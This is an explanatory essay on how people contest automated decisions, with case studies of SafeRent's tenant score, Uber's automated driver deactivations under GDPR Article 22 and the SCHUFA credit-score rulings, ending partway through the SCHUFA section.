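# Objecting to a deployed AI system: appeals, feedback, bug bounties and whistleblowing, and what they change

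## What it means to object to an AI system, and how to tell whether it worked

Organisations use automated systems to screen tenants, assess loans, remove online posts and answer questions, and these systems are sometimes wrong. A contestation channel is any recognised way for a person to object to a system's behaviour and expect someone to consider the objection. The familiar example is an appeal to the organisation that made the decision. Other channels include lawsuits, complaints to a regulator, ratings of a chatbot's answers, rewards for reporting flaws (bug bounties) and disclosures by employees (whistleblowing). The systems range from a handful of fixed rules to large language models, but the channels are similar enough to study together.

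In the spring of 2021, Mary Louis applied for a flat in Malden, Massachusetts, with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that covers most of a low-income tenant's rent. The management company refused her because her score from SafeRent Solutions, a tenant-screening firm, was too low. Louis appealed and sent references from two landlords to show that she had paid her rent early or on time for 16 years (Bedayn, 2024, *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case*). The management company replied: "We do not accept appeals and cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening."

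She could still dispute errors in the records behind the score, complain to a housing regulator, or sue, which she eventually did. Someone outside the company could have tested the score with applications that differed in only one respect, such as the use of a voucher. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) traces the use of testing in American fair-housing enforcement back to 1968. The tester could then have sent SafeRent a flaw report, a structured account of unwanted behaviour from someone outside the developer. A careful tester would first want a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and within stated rules.

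An employee of SafeRent could have raised the problem with managers or gone to a regulator. Such a report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids retaliation for it. Employees may also know things that nobody else can find out. Louis's *Amended Complaint* (2022) alleges that SafeRent told neither applicants nor landlords how it weighted the factors in the score.

### Contestability, explanation, recourse and oversight

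Contestability is, roughly, a person's ability to object to what a system did and get a review that can change the result, though scholars differ on its scope. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of public submissions on Australia's AI ethics framework, found no consensus on what the term means, although the submissions treated it as a protection for individuals and emphasized human review. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) uses a much broader definition, under which a contestable system stays open to human intervention throughout its life, including during its design.

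The broader view has some support among people subject to such systems. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes. They asked about a risk score that Amsterdam had designed to detect illegal holiday lets but had not deployed. The interviewees wanted help making sense of a decision, support from officials and from others in the same position, and a clear answer about who was responsible, little of which an appeal form provides.

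An explanation gives a person the reasons for a decision. In Stewart's example, someone learns that their risk score was 0.73. They now understand the decision but cannot check the calculation, compare themselves with similar applicants or see what would happen if a disputed fact changed.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make the gap precise. In a simplified version of their notation, let y be 1 if an applicant would in fact pay the rent and 0 if not. Nobody can observe y in advance, so a landlord who had perfect statistics would look at the facts x about the applicant, work out the true probability p(x) that she will pay, and accept her if p(x) exceeds some threshold t. Real landlords have a model's estimate m instead of p, and recorded facts z that may differ from x. They accept her if m(z) exceeds t. A refusal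 can therefore be wrong in two senses:

- It is *normatively* wrong if the applicant would have paid (y = 1).
- It is *epistemically* wrong if p(x) exceeds t, so that the landlord's own rule, applied to the right facts and the right probability, would have let her in.

Common explanation methods describe how a model's output changes when its inputs change. If the change is absurd, such as a higher income lowering the score, the model is wrong about some case similar to this applicant's, but not necessarily about hers. Freiesleben and colleagues identify better grounds for reversal: a false entry in the record, equally good models that disagree about the person, or a neglected fact that outweighs the rest. Louis's sixteen years of paid rent seems to be such a neglected fact, and she supplied it without having received any explanation of her score.

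Recourse means changing oneself to get a better result next time. Louis would have been using recourse if she had paid off old debts and applied again. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, say that recourse aims at a future decision, while contestation aims at a past one. Recourse also assumes the original decision was right, so it gives the operator no reason to look for a fault. Huang and Grote add that in contestation the person affected has to find the error, whereas developers and deployers have to show that a model is reliable overall.

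Human oversight is review that happens without anyone requesting it, such as a bank employee checking the cases in which a model reports low confidence. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lists human intervention and contesting the decision as separate rights. It makes sense to keep them separate because an overseer who never hears from the applicant has only the recorded facts z to go on. Alfrink and colleagues report the argument that a "human in the loop" is insufficient unless the person affected and the human controller can exchange arguments about the case.

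### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), wrote that people can respond to an organisation that is getting worse by leaving (exit) or by complaining and pressing for improvement (voice). Contestation channels are all forms of voice. A chatbot subscriber who dislikes a new model has both options, and the threat to cancel gives the complaint more weight. Louis had very little chance of exit, because SafeRent's customer was the landlord. According to the *Amended Complaint*, a landlord who disliked the scores could hire a different vendor, while SafeRent screened applicants for at least hundreds of properties. An applicant who walked away might well get the same score at the next building. People scored by a tax office or benefits agency usually cannot leave, so they have only voice. *Effective Voice* (2020), a study of online communities, observes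 that in many settings the available forms of voice bring redress only when decision-makers choose to listen.

### Six steps from an error to a change

An objection can have an effect at several points, and it helps to take them in order:

1. Notice: the person learns that an automated system played a part and that they can object.
2. Filing: the person uses a channel. Uptake is the share of people with the right to use a channel who do so.
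3. Review: someone considers the objection and decides it. The reversal rate is the share of decided objections in which the original decision changes, wholly or partly.
4. Individual remedy: the operator corrects the result for the person who objected and leaves the system as it was.
5. System change: the operator alters the model, its training, its thresholds or the rules around it, which affects later cases.
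6. Deployment change: someone with the power to do so withdraws, pauses, restricts or restores the system.

The early steps come from the sociology of law. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat described how people must first recognize that they have been injured ("naming"), then form a grievance against someone ("blaming"), and only then start a dispute ("claiming"). Most earlier research started with disputes, so it missed the injuries that never became disputes.

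Naming the system may not be enough to give someone notice of it. The refusal Louis received mentioned a "SafeRent tenancy score", but Shelterforce (2025), a housing publication, reports that she understood the refusal as a judgement on her credit and felt betrayed by the manager who had told her that her credit would not be a problem. Months later, a legal aid lawyer explained that a screening service was behind the refusal.

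Losses at the early steps multiply. Take an invented system that has made 1,000 wrong decisions:

| Step | Share who get through | People left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learn that they can object | 60% | 600 |
| File an objection | 10% | 60 |
| Receive a decision on it | 80% | 48 |
| Get the wrong decision reversed | 75% | 36 |

Although the reviewers in this example do fairly well, 964 people still have the wrong result. Perfect reviewers would raise corrections from 36 to 48, while persuading 20% of informed people to file, instead of 10%, would raise them to 72.

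Changing the system, by contrast, also helps people who never filed an objection. Suppose one bad rule caused 400 of the 1,000 errors, and a reviewer spots it while working through the 48 objections. If the operator removes the rule, the next batch of cases contains 600 errors instead of 1,000. People in the first batch gain nothing unless the operator also reopens old cases. Withdrawing the system would eliminate all 1,000 errors, though its replacement would make errors too.

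A successful appeal doesn't automatically change the AI system, since the clerk who reverses a decision may have no contact with the engineers who maintain the model. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the resulting rule changes, which would at least let outsiders see whether appeals lead to changes in the system.

The later steps also do not have to come in order. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) traced 43 disputes and found that some led to wide changes without individual remedies, while others did the reverse. Character.AI, a chatbot company, restricted minors' access to its chats before any of the individual lawsuits against it had ended. In Arkansas, where an algorithm had cut disabled people's hours of home care, the state granted back pay but resisted auditing or withdrawing the algorithm.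 Promised changes can also stall. Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace a formula for setting care budgets and had not finished by 2026. Pi and colleagues worked from public sources and chose cases for variety, so their collection shows which outcomes are possible but gives little evidence of how common they are.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

People who appeal are not a random sample of the people a system has judged. If the invented example is extended to 10,000 refusals, 1,000 of them wrong, the error rate is 10%. Most of the other 9,000 people know that the refusal was right, and only 15 of them object. Twelve get a decision, and reviewers uphold all 12 refusals. Including the objections from people wrongly refused, reviewers have now decided 60 objections and reversed 36 refusals. The reversal rate is therefore 60%, six times the error rate.

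The reversal rate can also fall below the error rate, for example when an appeal takes one click and many people with hopeless cases file. Some reviewers also distort the rate by overturning sound decisions because a new document has arrived, or by upholding bad ones out of habit. So although members of private US Medicare plans rarely appeal a denial but often win when they do, this doesn't show that most denials are wrong. The count of reversals is more informative than the rate because, if the reviewers are right, it sets a minimum on the number of errors.

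Court cases go through even more filters. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions and counted as a success any judgment for the plaintiff, injunction, adverse regulatory finding or settlement of at least $50,000. By that measure, 102 of the 120 resolved cases succeeded. Challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases where they had some access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none.

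Stewart explicitly declines to conclude that access to evidence wins cases. Lawyers turn away clients whose claims they cannot prove, and a strong case may be what persuades a judge to order disclosure. The coding of "access" also partly measures how good the case already was, because in borderline cases Stewart, the only coder, recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general.

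### When to credit an objection with a change

A change that follows an objection may have a different cause. Operators revise their systems all the time, and complaints tend to coincide with press coverage, lawsuits and new laws. The objection is more likely to be the cause if the operator credits it, if the change came soon afterwards and addressed what people objected to, and if no other explanation fits as well. But the operator's account is less reliable when the company has a motive to deny the complaint's influence, as in litigation, or to claim that it listened, as when it is trying to attract users.

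SafeRent's change is easy to attribute because its timing and content both match the lawsuit against it. In November 2024 a federal judge approved a settlement of Louis's class action for more than $2.2 million. SafeRent agreed to stop showing a score for applicants with housing vouchers. Cohen Milstein, a law firm for the plaintiffs, describes that term as nationwide and the settlement as lasting five years. A third party accepted by the plaintiffs must validate any new screening score that SafeRent plans to use. SafeRent was also under pressure from the US Department of Justice, which had supported the plaintiffs' position that the law could apply to the company, and from a separate housing case in Connecticut that it had faced under its former name. But the lawsuit deserves the credit for the restriction on scores, because that restriction is a term of the settlement.

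SafeRent admitted no fault and maintained that its scores were lawful. *Mass rental applicants using housing vouchers settle discrimination lawsuit* (2024) reports the company's explanation for settling, which was that defending the score "would divert time and resources". The lawsuit led SafeRent to change its product, but there is no sign that the company changed its opinion of it. Louis's original appeal to the management company achieved nothing, and she ended up in a flat that cost $200 more in a less desirable area.

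Character.AI's restriction on minors is harder to attribute to one channel, because journalists, regulators and families with lawsuits were all pressing the company at once. Outside pressure seems to have produced the change, but the sequence of events doesn't show which source was responsible.

### Perceived fairness

Much research on contestability measures how fair a process seems, which is much easier to study than whether an appeal works. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the more careful experiments. In it, 267 online participants read about Kim, a fictional applicant whose bank had used an algorithm to reject a loan request. The researchers randomly varied four things: whether the bank explained the decision, whether an employee checked low-confidence cases, whether the loan was for a house or a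 holiday, and what kind of appeal Kim had. Kim either had no appeal, could object and add information, or could get a new decision from a different human. Participants rated the process on a scale from −3 to 3.

The option to appeal raised ratings of procedural fairness and accounted for about 14% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. The two kinds of appeal raised ratings by about the same amount. Human oversight had no detectable effect, and a Bayesian test gave moderate support to the hypothesis that it has none. This fits the distinction between contestation and oversight, since participants valued Kim's ability to object, and a checker whom Kim never dealt with did not replace it.

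Even so, participants did not think the appeal gave Kim much power. The average rating for having a voice in the process rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 and −0.65 with the two versions, still negative. Ratings for influence over the outcome stayed below −1 throughout. These breakdowns were exploratory, and the wider evidence is mixed. Yurrita and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which no appeal design improved perceived fairness.

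The larger problem for judging whether objecting works is that nobody in the experiment appealed. Kim filed nothing, no reviewer decided anything, and the participants had no loan at stake. They rated a description of a process, and a bank could have earned the same ratings with that description and then rejected every appeal unread.

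## Uber drivers and the European right to contest automated decisions

Uber drivers can work only while their account in the app is active. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber deactivated some accounts in Europe for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. A Dutch court and the Dutch data protection authority have each found that humans had no meaningful part in some of those decisions. Unlike Mary Louis, whose appeal the management company refused to hear, the drivers had a legal right under Article 22 of the GDPR to contest a decision made by software. They tried to enforce it through a regulator and the courts.

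### How Article 22 works

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Deactivating a driver's account is easily significant enough, because it stops the driver's income and may end the contract. Any type of software can count as automated processing, from a fixed rule that suspends everyone whose rating falls below a threshold to a neural network.

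Most disputes are about the word "solely". A company could otherwise escape the article by having an employee click "confirm" on every result, so guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require the human involvement to be meaningful. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"; Metikoš, 2023), a legal scholar's note on the Uber litigation, explains that meaningful involvement must be more than symbolic and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice later widened the article's reach in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, holding that a score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

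A solely automated decision with serious effects is unlawful unless one of three exceptions applies:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the company.
- EU or national law authorises it.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still, at a minimum, let the person get a human to intervene, state their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must set out suitable safeguards.

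The legal effect of human review therefore depends on when it happens. Meaningful review before a decision is made takes the decision outside Article 22. Review afterwards, at the driver's request, is only a safeguard and doesn't make the decision lawful unless one of the exceptions also applies, so a company that suspends drivers automatically may be breaking the law even if it hears their appeals conscientiously.

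People can't easily contest a decision if they don't know that software made it, or on what grounds. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require companies to tell people about solely automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Article 15 lets a person ask for the same information later. How much companies must disclose is disputed. Metikoš recounts a narrow reading from 2017, in which the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and colleagues argued that a company has to describe only how its system works in general, because the GDPR mentions an explanation of an individual decision only in its preamble. On that reading, Uber could tell a driver only that its software looks for irregular trips, and the driver still wouldn't know how to answer the accusation.

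Bayamlioğlu argues in *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* that the right to contest is the core remedy in Article 22, so people must receive information good enough to contest a decision. Bayamlioğlu also accepts that explanations are limited because some systems are too complex for a lay person to follow and some details would help competitors or cheats. The paper therefore proposes adding institutional oversight and technical scrutiny of the system, so that contesting a decision does not depend entirely on what the affected person can understand.

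### A complaint in France and two lawsuits in Amsterdam

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to the CNIL, the French data protection regulator, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint covered the information Uber gave drivers, its transfers of their data outside the EU, and automated deactivation. The association added to the complaint in 2021. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country of a company's European headquarters leads the investigation, so the complaint went to the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Dutch investigation into the data transfers began in April 2021.

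Other drivers, most of them British, sued Uber in Amsterdam with the support of the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) and Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that helps workers obtain their data. Two of these cases concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently deactivated for alleged fraud.

Six drivers won the first case by default because Uber did not contest it, according to UNLEASH's *HR tech gone wrong* (2021). The court annulled the deactivations as solely automated decisions. Uber had one week to restore the accounts, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), and UNLEASH put the compensation at more than €100,000 in total. The judgment is weak evidence about how Uber made its decisions, since the court heard only the drivers' side. What the drivers finally received is also unclear, because both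 accounts date from the weeks after the judgment became public in April 2021, too early to establish whether Uber obeyed the order or had it set aside.

Uber did defend the second case, which four drivers had brought. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling, software detected possible fraud, and two employees of a risk team then had to agree before Uber deactivated the driver. In March 2021 the district court accepted that humans had made the decisions.

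In the same month, the same court ordered Ola, a competitor of Uber, to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation. Uber's drivers could not use that right as long as the two employees counted as the decision-makers.

### The reviewers in Krakow

The drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for three of the four. According to *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber's fraud software applied dozens of rules to look for several kinds of fraud, which makes it closer to a checklist than to a modern AI model. The analysis also describes internal protocols that told Uber's risk team to consider facts and circumstances beyond the software's output before confirming a fraud, which on paper is meaningful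 review.

Uber could not show that this happened in practice. It did not explain how the reviewers had influenced the three decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. The deactivation messages did not specify what the three had done wrong, and Uber told all four drivers that its decision was final. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures of Uber's risk team talking to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. The court concluded that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers.

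The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and the driver did not dispute this, which was enough to make real human involvement plausible.

The ruling was based on what Uber could prove, and it didn't establish how often the reviewers disagreed with the software. A team that clears a third of the drivers it reviews can have the same organisation chart and protocols as a team that clears none. Only Uber had the records to show which kind of team it had, so it seems fair that the lack of evidence counted against it. In 2025 the Dutch authority consulted on guidance that would set much the same requirement for every company. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, the draft required reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and to use it when a case warrants it.

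After finding that the three decisions were solely automated, the court considered what explanation Uber owed the drivers. Uber argued that details of its fraud checks were trade secrets, which drivers could use to evade the checks and competitors could copy. The court said this might justify withholding some information, but not all of it. Metikoš reports that Uber had to disclose the factors it had considered and their weight at an aggregate level. The court required the information to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision, which goes well beyond Wachter and colleagues' narrow reading.

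Metikoš calls the ruling a partial victory, because the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. The fourth driver's case seems to illustrate the problem. Because of the interview, the decision counted as a human one, so the driver had no basis for demanding an explanation of the software, even though it may have played a large part in the accusation. Metikoš prefers the position of the Austrian regulator, which in 2020 granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated.

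### Penalties for not explaining

Although the drivers had won the right to an explanation, the Amsterdam District Court found on 5 October 2023 that Uber had still not complied in the case of two of them, one from the UK and one from Portugal. The fullest account is ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, written by the union on the winning side. According to the union, Uber had supplied more information about its human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing meaningful about the profiling or the factors behind the decisions. Uber also argued again that the deactivations had not been automated.

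The court held that Uber owed the two drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus an uncapped €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an entry in an EU agency's database, records the same amounts. The €584,000 equals 146 days at the daily rate. The ADCU quotes a passage in which the judge suggested that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid revealing how its business makes money.

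The penalties, which were large for two individuals, were meant to make Uber hand over an explanation that the drivers could have used to challenge the accusation of fraud. They did not compensate anyone for lost work. The union announced its legal challenge in October 2020, and three years later the two drivers were still trying to find out why Uber had deactivated them.

### The fine of €825 million

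The Dutch authority reached its own decision on automated deactivation on 17 August 2026 and announced it four days later. It fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest penalty under the GDPR so far (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Reuters). The decision covers events between 2018 and 2022. The authority found that Uber had broken Article 22, and had also broken Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about its automated decisions.

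According to the CNIL, the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in both temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. The suspected fraud included taking detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them.

The list leaves out permanent deactivation for fraud, which was the subject of the Amsterdam lawsuits. Uber told Reuters that its fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. The regulator's findings are compatible with Uber's claim about human review, but the Court of Appeal had looked at three such reviews and found them close to symbolic. Uber and the regulator directly disagree about deactivations based on ratings, since Uber says it has never automated any permanent deactivations.

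Uber also called the fine disproportionate, arguing in part that few drivers were affected. It said that 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one of the three kinds of deactivation and a single year, which was probably unusual because of the pandemic. Temporary suspensions may have been far more common, but the authority has not published a count of the drivers affected. Uber is right, though, that the size of the fine is a poor measure of the harm to drivers. The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, about €1.78 billion for Uber by PPC Land's calculation, and the authority set the fine at a little under half of that.

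Uber has appealed. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, stated in October 2026 that no court had yet given a final decision (EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). The appeal could take years. PPC Land reports that Uber is still fighting fines that the Dutch authority imposed in 2023 and 2024.

### Whether Uber changed its process

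Uber's system did change. The EDPB states that Uber has stopped the violations. In its defence, the company said in a statement carried by ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" and that Uber's process now includes human reviews and a chance to appeal.

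When and why Uber made the change is much less clear. The violations that the authority found end in 2022, which suggests that Uber changed its process around then, but neither the EDPB nor Uber gives a date or describes what replaced the automatic deactivations. If 2022 is about right, the change came after the French complaint, the start of the Dutch investigation and the first lawsuits, but before the appeal ruling, the penalties and the fine. In that case, none of the later events can have caused it, although Uber may well have expected them.

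The complaint and the lawsuits targeted the practice that Uber dropped, so they are plausible causes of the change. Uber has not credited them, but it has good reason not to while it is appealing a fine. It also faced pressure from a law on platform work that the European Commission proposed in December 2021. The final version requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The evidence doesn't show how much each of these influenced Uber, which might have changed its process for its own reasons.

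The dispute over Article 22 has moved from deactivation to Uber's automated systems for setting drivers' pay and offering them rides. In 2026 WIE International, a Dutch foundation, brought a collective claim on behalf of drivers in seven countries, including the Netherlands, France and the UK. In its summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation argues that these systems also make solely automated decisions. It cites a preliminary estimate by the consultancy Oxera that 48% of the Dutch drivers studied came to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. The estimate is the claimants' own evidence, and the court has not yet ruled on it.

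### What the drivers received

The French complaint led the Dutch authority to fine Uber three times: €10 million in December 2023, €290 million in July 2024 for the data transfers, and then €824.99 million for the automated decisions, about €1.125 billion in total. The first fine concerned how poorly Uber had informed people of their rights. The decision, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), found that Uber had given drivers its guidance notes only in English and had answered requests for personal data in a form that was not easily accessible.

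If Uber's challenges to the fines fail, the money will go to the Dutch state. A regulator can fine a company for breaking Article 22 but doesn't award damages, so drivers who want compensation have to go to court. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that had helped the French drivers seek their data, told Reuters in August 2026 that it was preparing a class action to seek compensation.

The drivers who went to court did better as individuals, at least on paper. The default judgment awarded six of them more than €100,000, and the penalties for two others had reached €584,000 by October 2023. The total is roughly €684,000 for eight people, a little under a thousandth of the 2026 fine. Uber may not have paid the drivers any of this money. Only the default judgment ordered Uber to let drivers back on the platform.

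The regulator took six years after the complaint to rule that Uber should not have deactivated drivers automatically. This was partly because the complaint was large, and the regulator first dealt with the parts about information and data transfers. The ruling came too late to be much help to a driver who lost an account in 2018. The practice had ended years before the ruling, which in practice will mainly affect other companies that automate such decisions.

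### How many people use the right

None of this shows what share of affected people use Article 22. The 171 drivers behind the French complaint are an unknown fraction of those Uber deactivated, and some may have joined because of the complaint's other issues. The GDPR also doesn't require companies to publish how many people ask for human intervention or contest a decision, so there are no routine reports from which to calculate a rate.

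According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority published a survey in April 2026 in which almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they can ask for a human to step in when software decides something about them. People who know about the right may still not find out that a particular decision was automated, as the drivers' struggle for information shows. Complaining to a regulator also rarely leads to a fine. PPC Land cites EDPB statistics in which the Netherlands imposed fines in 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023.

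Low uptake of the right to contest automated decisions matters less in the EU because regulators treat Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition. Uber had to comply with it even if no driver objected, and a complaint from 171 people could lead to a decision about the treatment of drivers across Europe.

The UK has moved away from this approach. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with rules that generally permit solely automated decisions, as long as the organisation provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A ban with exceptions now applies only to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. The Act also writes the test of meaningful human involvement into law and lets the government specify by regulation what counts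 as meaningful.

Under the British rules, a company could probably suspend a driver automatically over low ratings if it told the driver and offered a genuine review afterwards. Human review would then depend much more on drivers objecting. If few did, few automated decisions would be reviewed, and the company would still have acted lawfully. The EU may adopt a similar approach. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions, and PPC Land argues that the Uber case would have looked different under that text.

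## The SCHUFA credit score: a court ruling and a redesigned model

Uber both ran the software and deactivated the drivers. In lending, a credit bureau usually calculates the score and a bank uses it to decide on the loan. A refused applicant who asks the bank for reasons may learn only that her score was too low. If she then asks the bureau, it can answer that the bank made the decision. The German credit bureau SCHUFA gave that answer in a dispute that began in 2018 and led to the main European ruling on automated scores.

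### How a score reaches a lender

SCHUFA is a private company that sells information about people's creditworthiness to banks, phone companies and other businesses. It holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population of Germany, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the country's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv). To predict whether someone will pay, SCHUFA groups them with people who have similar characteristics and looks at how that group behaved in the past. Someone more reliable than the rest of the group will get a score that is too low.

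In July 2018 a woman whom the court papers call OQ applied for a €5,000 loan from EasyCredit, a product of the German lender TeamBank. PPC Land reports that TeamBank used a SCHUFA scorecard made for EasyCredit, which attracted riskier borrowers than ordinary bank loans did. The scorecard gave OQ 85.96%. TeamBank classed this score as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of her missing a payment.

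OQ asked SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated the score and to delete some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, a position that Germany's Federal Court of Justice had accepted in 2014. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She challenged that decision before the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether Article 22 of the GDPR applied to SCHUFA.

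### When the score is the decision

The CJEU ruled on the question in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, case C-634/21. SCHUFA's scores were clearly automated, so the argument was about whether a score sent to a bank is a decision. The court held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will pay. The effects on applicants were significant enough because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. So if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the credit bureau makes an automated decision by producing it.

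The court was worried about a gap in the law. If the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision. The bank could not provide one either, since banks generally don't know how SCHUFA arrived at the score. The ruling puts the duty to explain on the company that has the information. It also means SCHUFA needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 to produce such scores lawfully.

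But the ruling applies only if the lender draws strongly on the score. A bank that also gives serious weight to income and collateral may not be doing so, and the same SCHUFA score would then fall outside Article 22. Applicants can rarely see how a bank reached its decision.

### What a refused customer can ask for

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the CJEU turned to what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained the check properly. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It added nothing after the judgment, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, still considered the duty to explain fulfilled.

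The information CK did get seemed to be wrong. It showed that she had very good credit, although the phone company had refused her for bad credit. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that, to check the information she was given, she needed the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU instead held that a customer can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. If Dun & Bradstreet had really produced two conflicting assessments, it had to explain the difference.

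The company also can't withhold information simply by calling it a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much of it the customer may see.

Wachter and colleagues' narrow reading of the GDPR is hard to defend after this judgment. But customers mostly have to trust the company's explanation unless a regulator or court examines the underlying material. Being told that an older bank account would have produced a better score is also more useful for improving a future score than for contesting the current one.

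### The German courts

OQ won in Wiesbaden in late 2025. According to PPC Land, the court held that SCHUFA must tell her which of her data it had used, rank the factors by influence, and explain why 85.96% counted as a high risk. SCHUFA could keep its formulas and comparison groups secret. The commissioner must now act against SCHUFA, though the court let him choose how, according to IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce.

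Her case had unusually good evidence about the lender. TeamBank had confirmed to the commissioner that it requested the special score for every application. It argued that the score was one factor among many, but the court inferred from the custom-made model that the score carried a lot of weight.

More than seven years after OQ was refused a loan, a court ordered a regulator to get her an explanation. The judgment did not give her the loan and could still be appealed. SCHUFA had told the CJEU that it had already erased the disputed score.

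PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reviews cases in which other people sued SCHUFA directly, with mixed results. In 2025 regional courts awarded claimants €1,000 in Bamberg and €3,000 in Bayreuth. The Bayreuth judges presumed that businesses which pay for a score rely on it, and left SCHUFA to prove otherwise. SCHUFA said it would appeal. Higher regional courts in Munich and Nuremberg rejected similar claims because the claimants had not shown that the score determined a particular decision about them. The Munich court took the position in OLG München, *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025* (2025), that Article 22 doesn't protect people from the mere calculation of a probability.

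The rulings had settled who must explain the score, but they left claimants with a new problem of proof. Claimants could show that SCHUFA had sent a score, but only the bank knew how it had used the score.

On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice partly overturned the judgments in four such cases and sent them back to Dresden to be reheard, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). Schebitz's *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (2026) reports that SCHUFA had already given the claimants their stored data, the scores it had sent out over the previous twelve months, and the types of data used with the associated default risks. The claimants also wanted to know the method behind the scores. Nicolas's *SCHUFA-Urteil* (2026) explains that the right to know this depends on whether the business based its decision substantially on the score.

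It isn't clear whether SCHUFA or consumers gained more from the judgment. Schebitz thinks it brings clarity but makes things harder for consumers. Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, reports that SCHUFA owes no further information for now, but that the court also strengthened consumers' position on proof.

### The new score

In March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a score that people can look up online for free and recalculate themselves. The old scores drew on more than 250 criteria, according to a conference presentation by Blasek (2025). Consumers saw a general score, such as 99.62%, while banks and online shops received different ones. Blasek notes that SCHUFA disclosed the general type of method, such as logistic regression, but not which items went into a person's score or how they were weighted.

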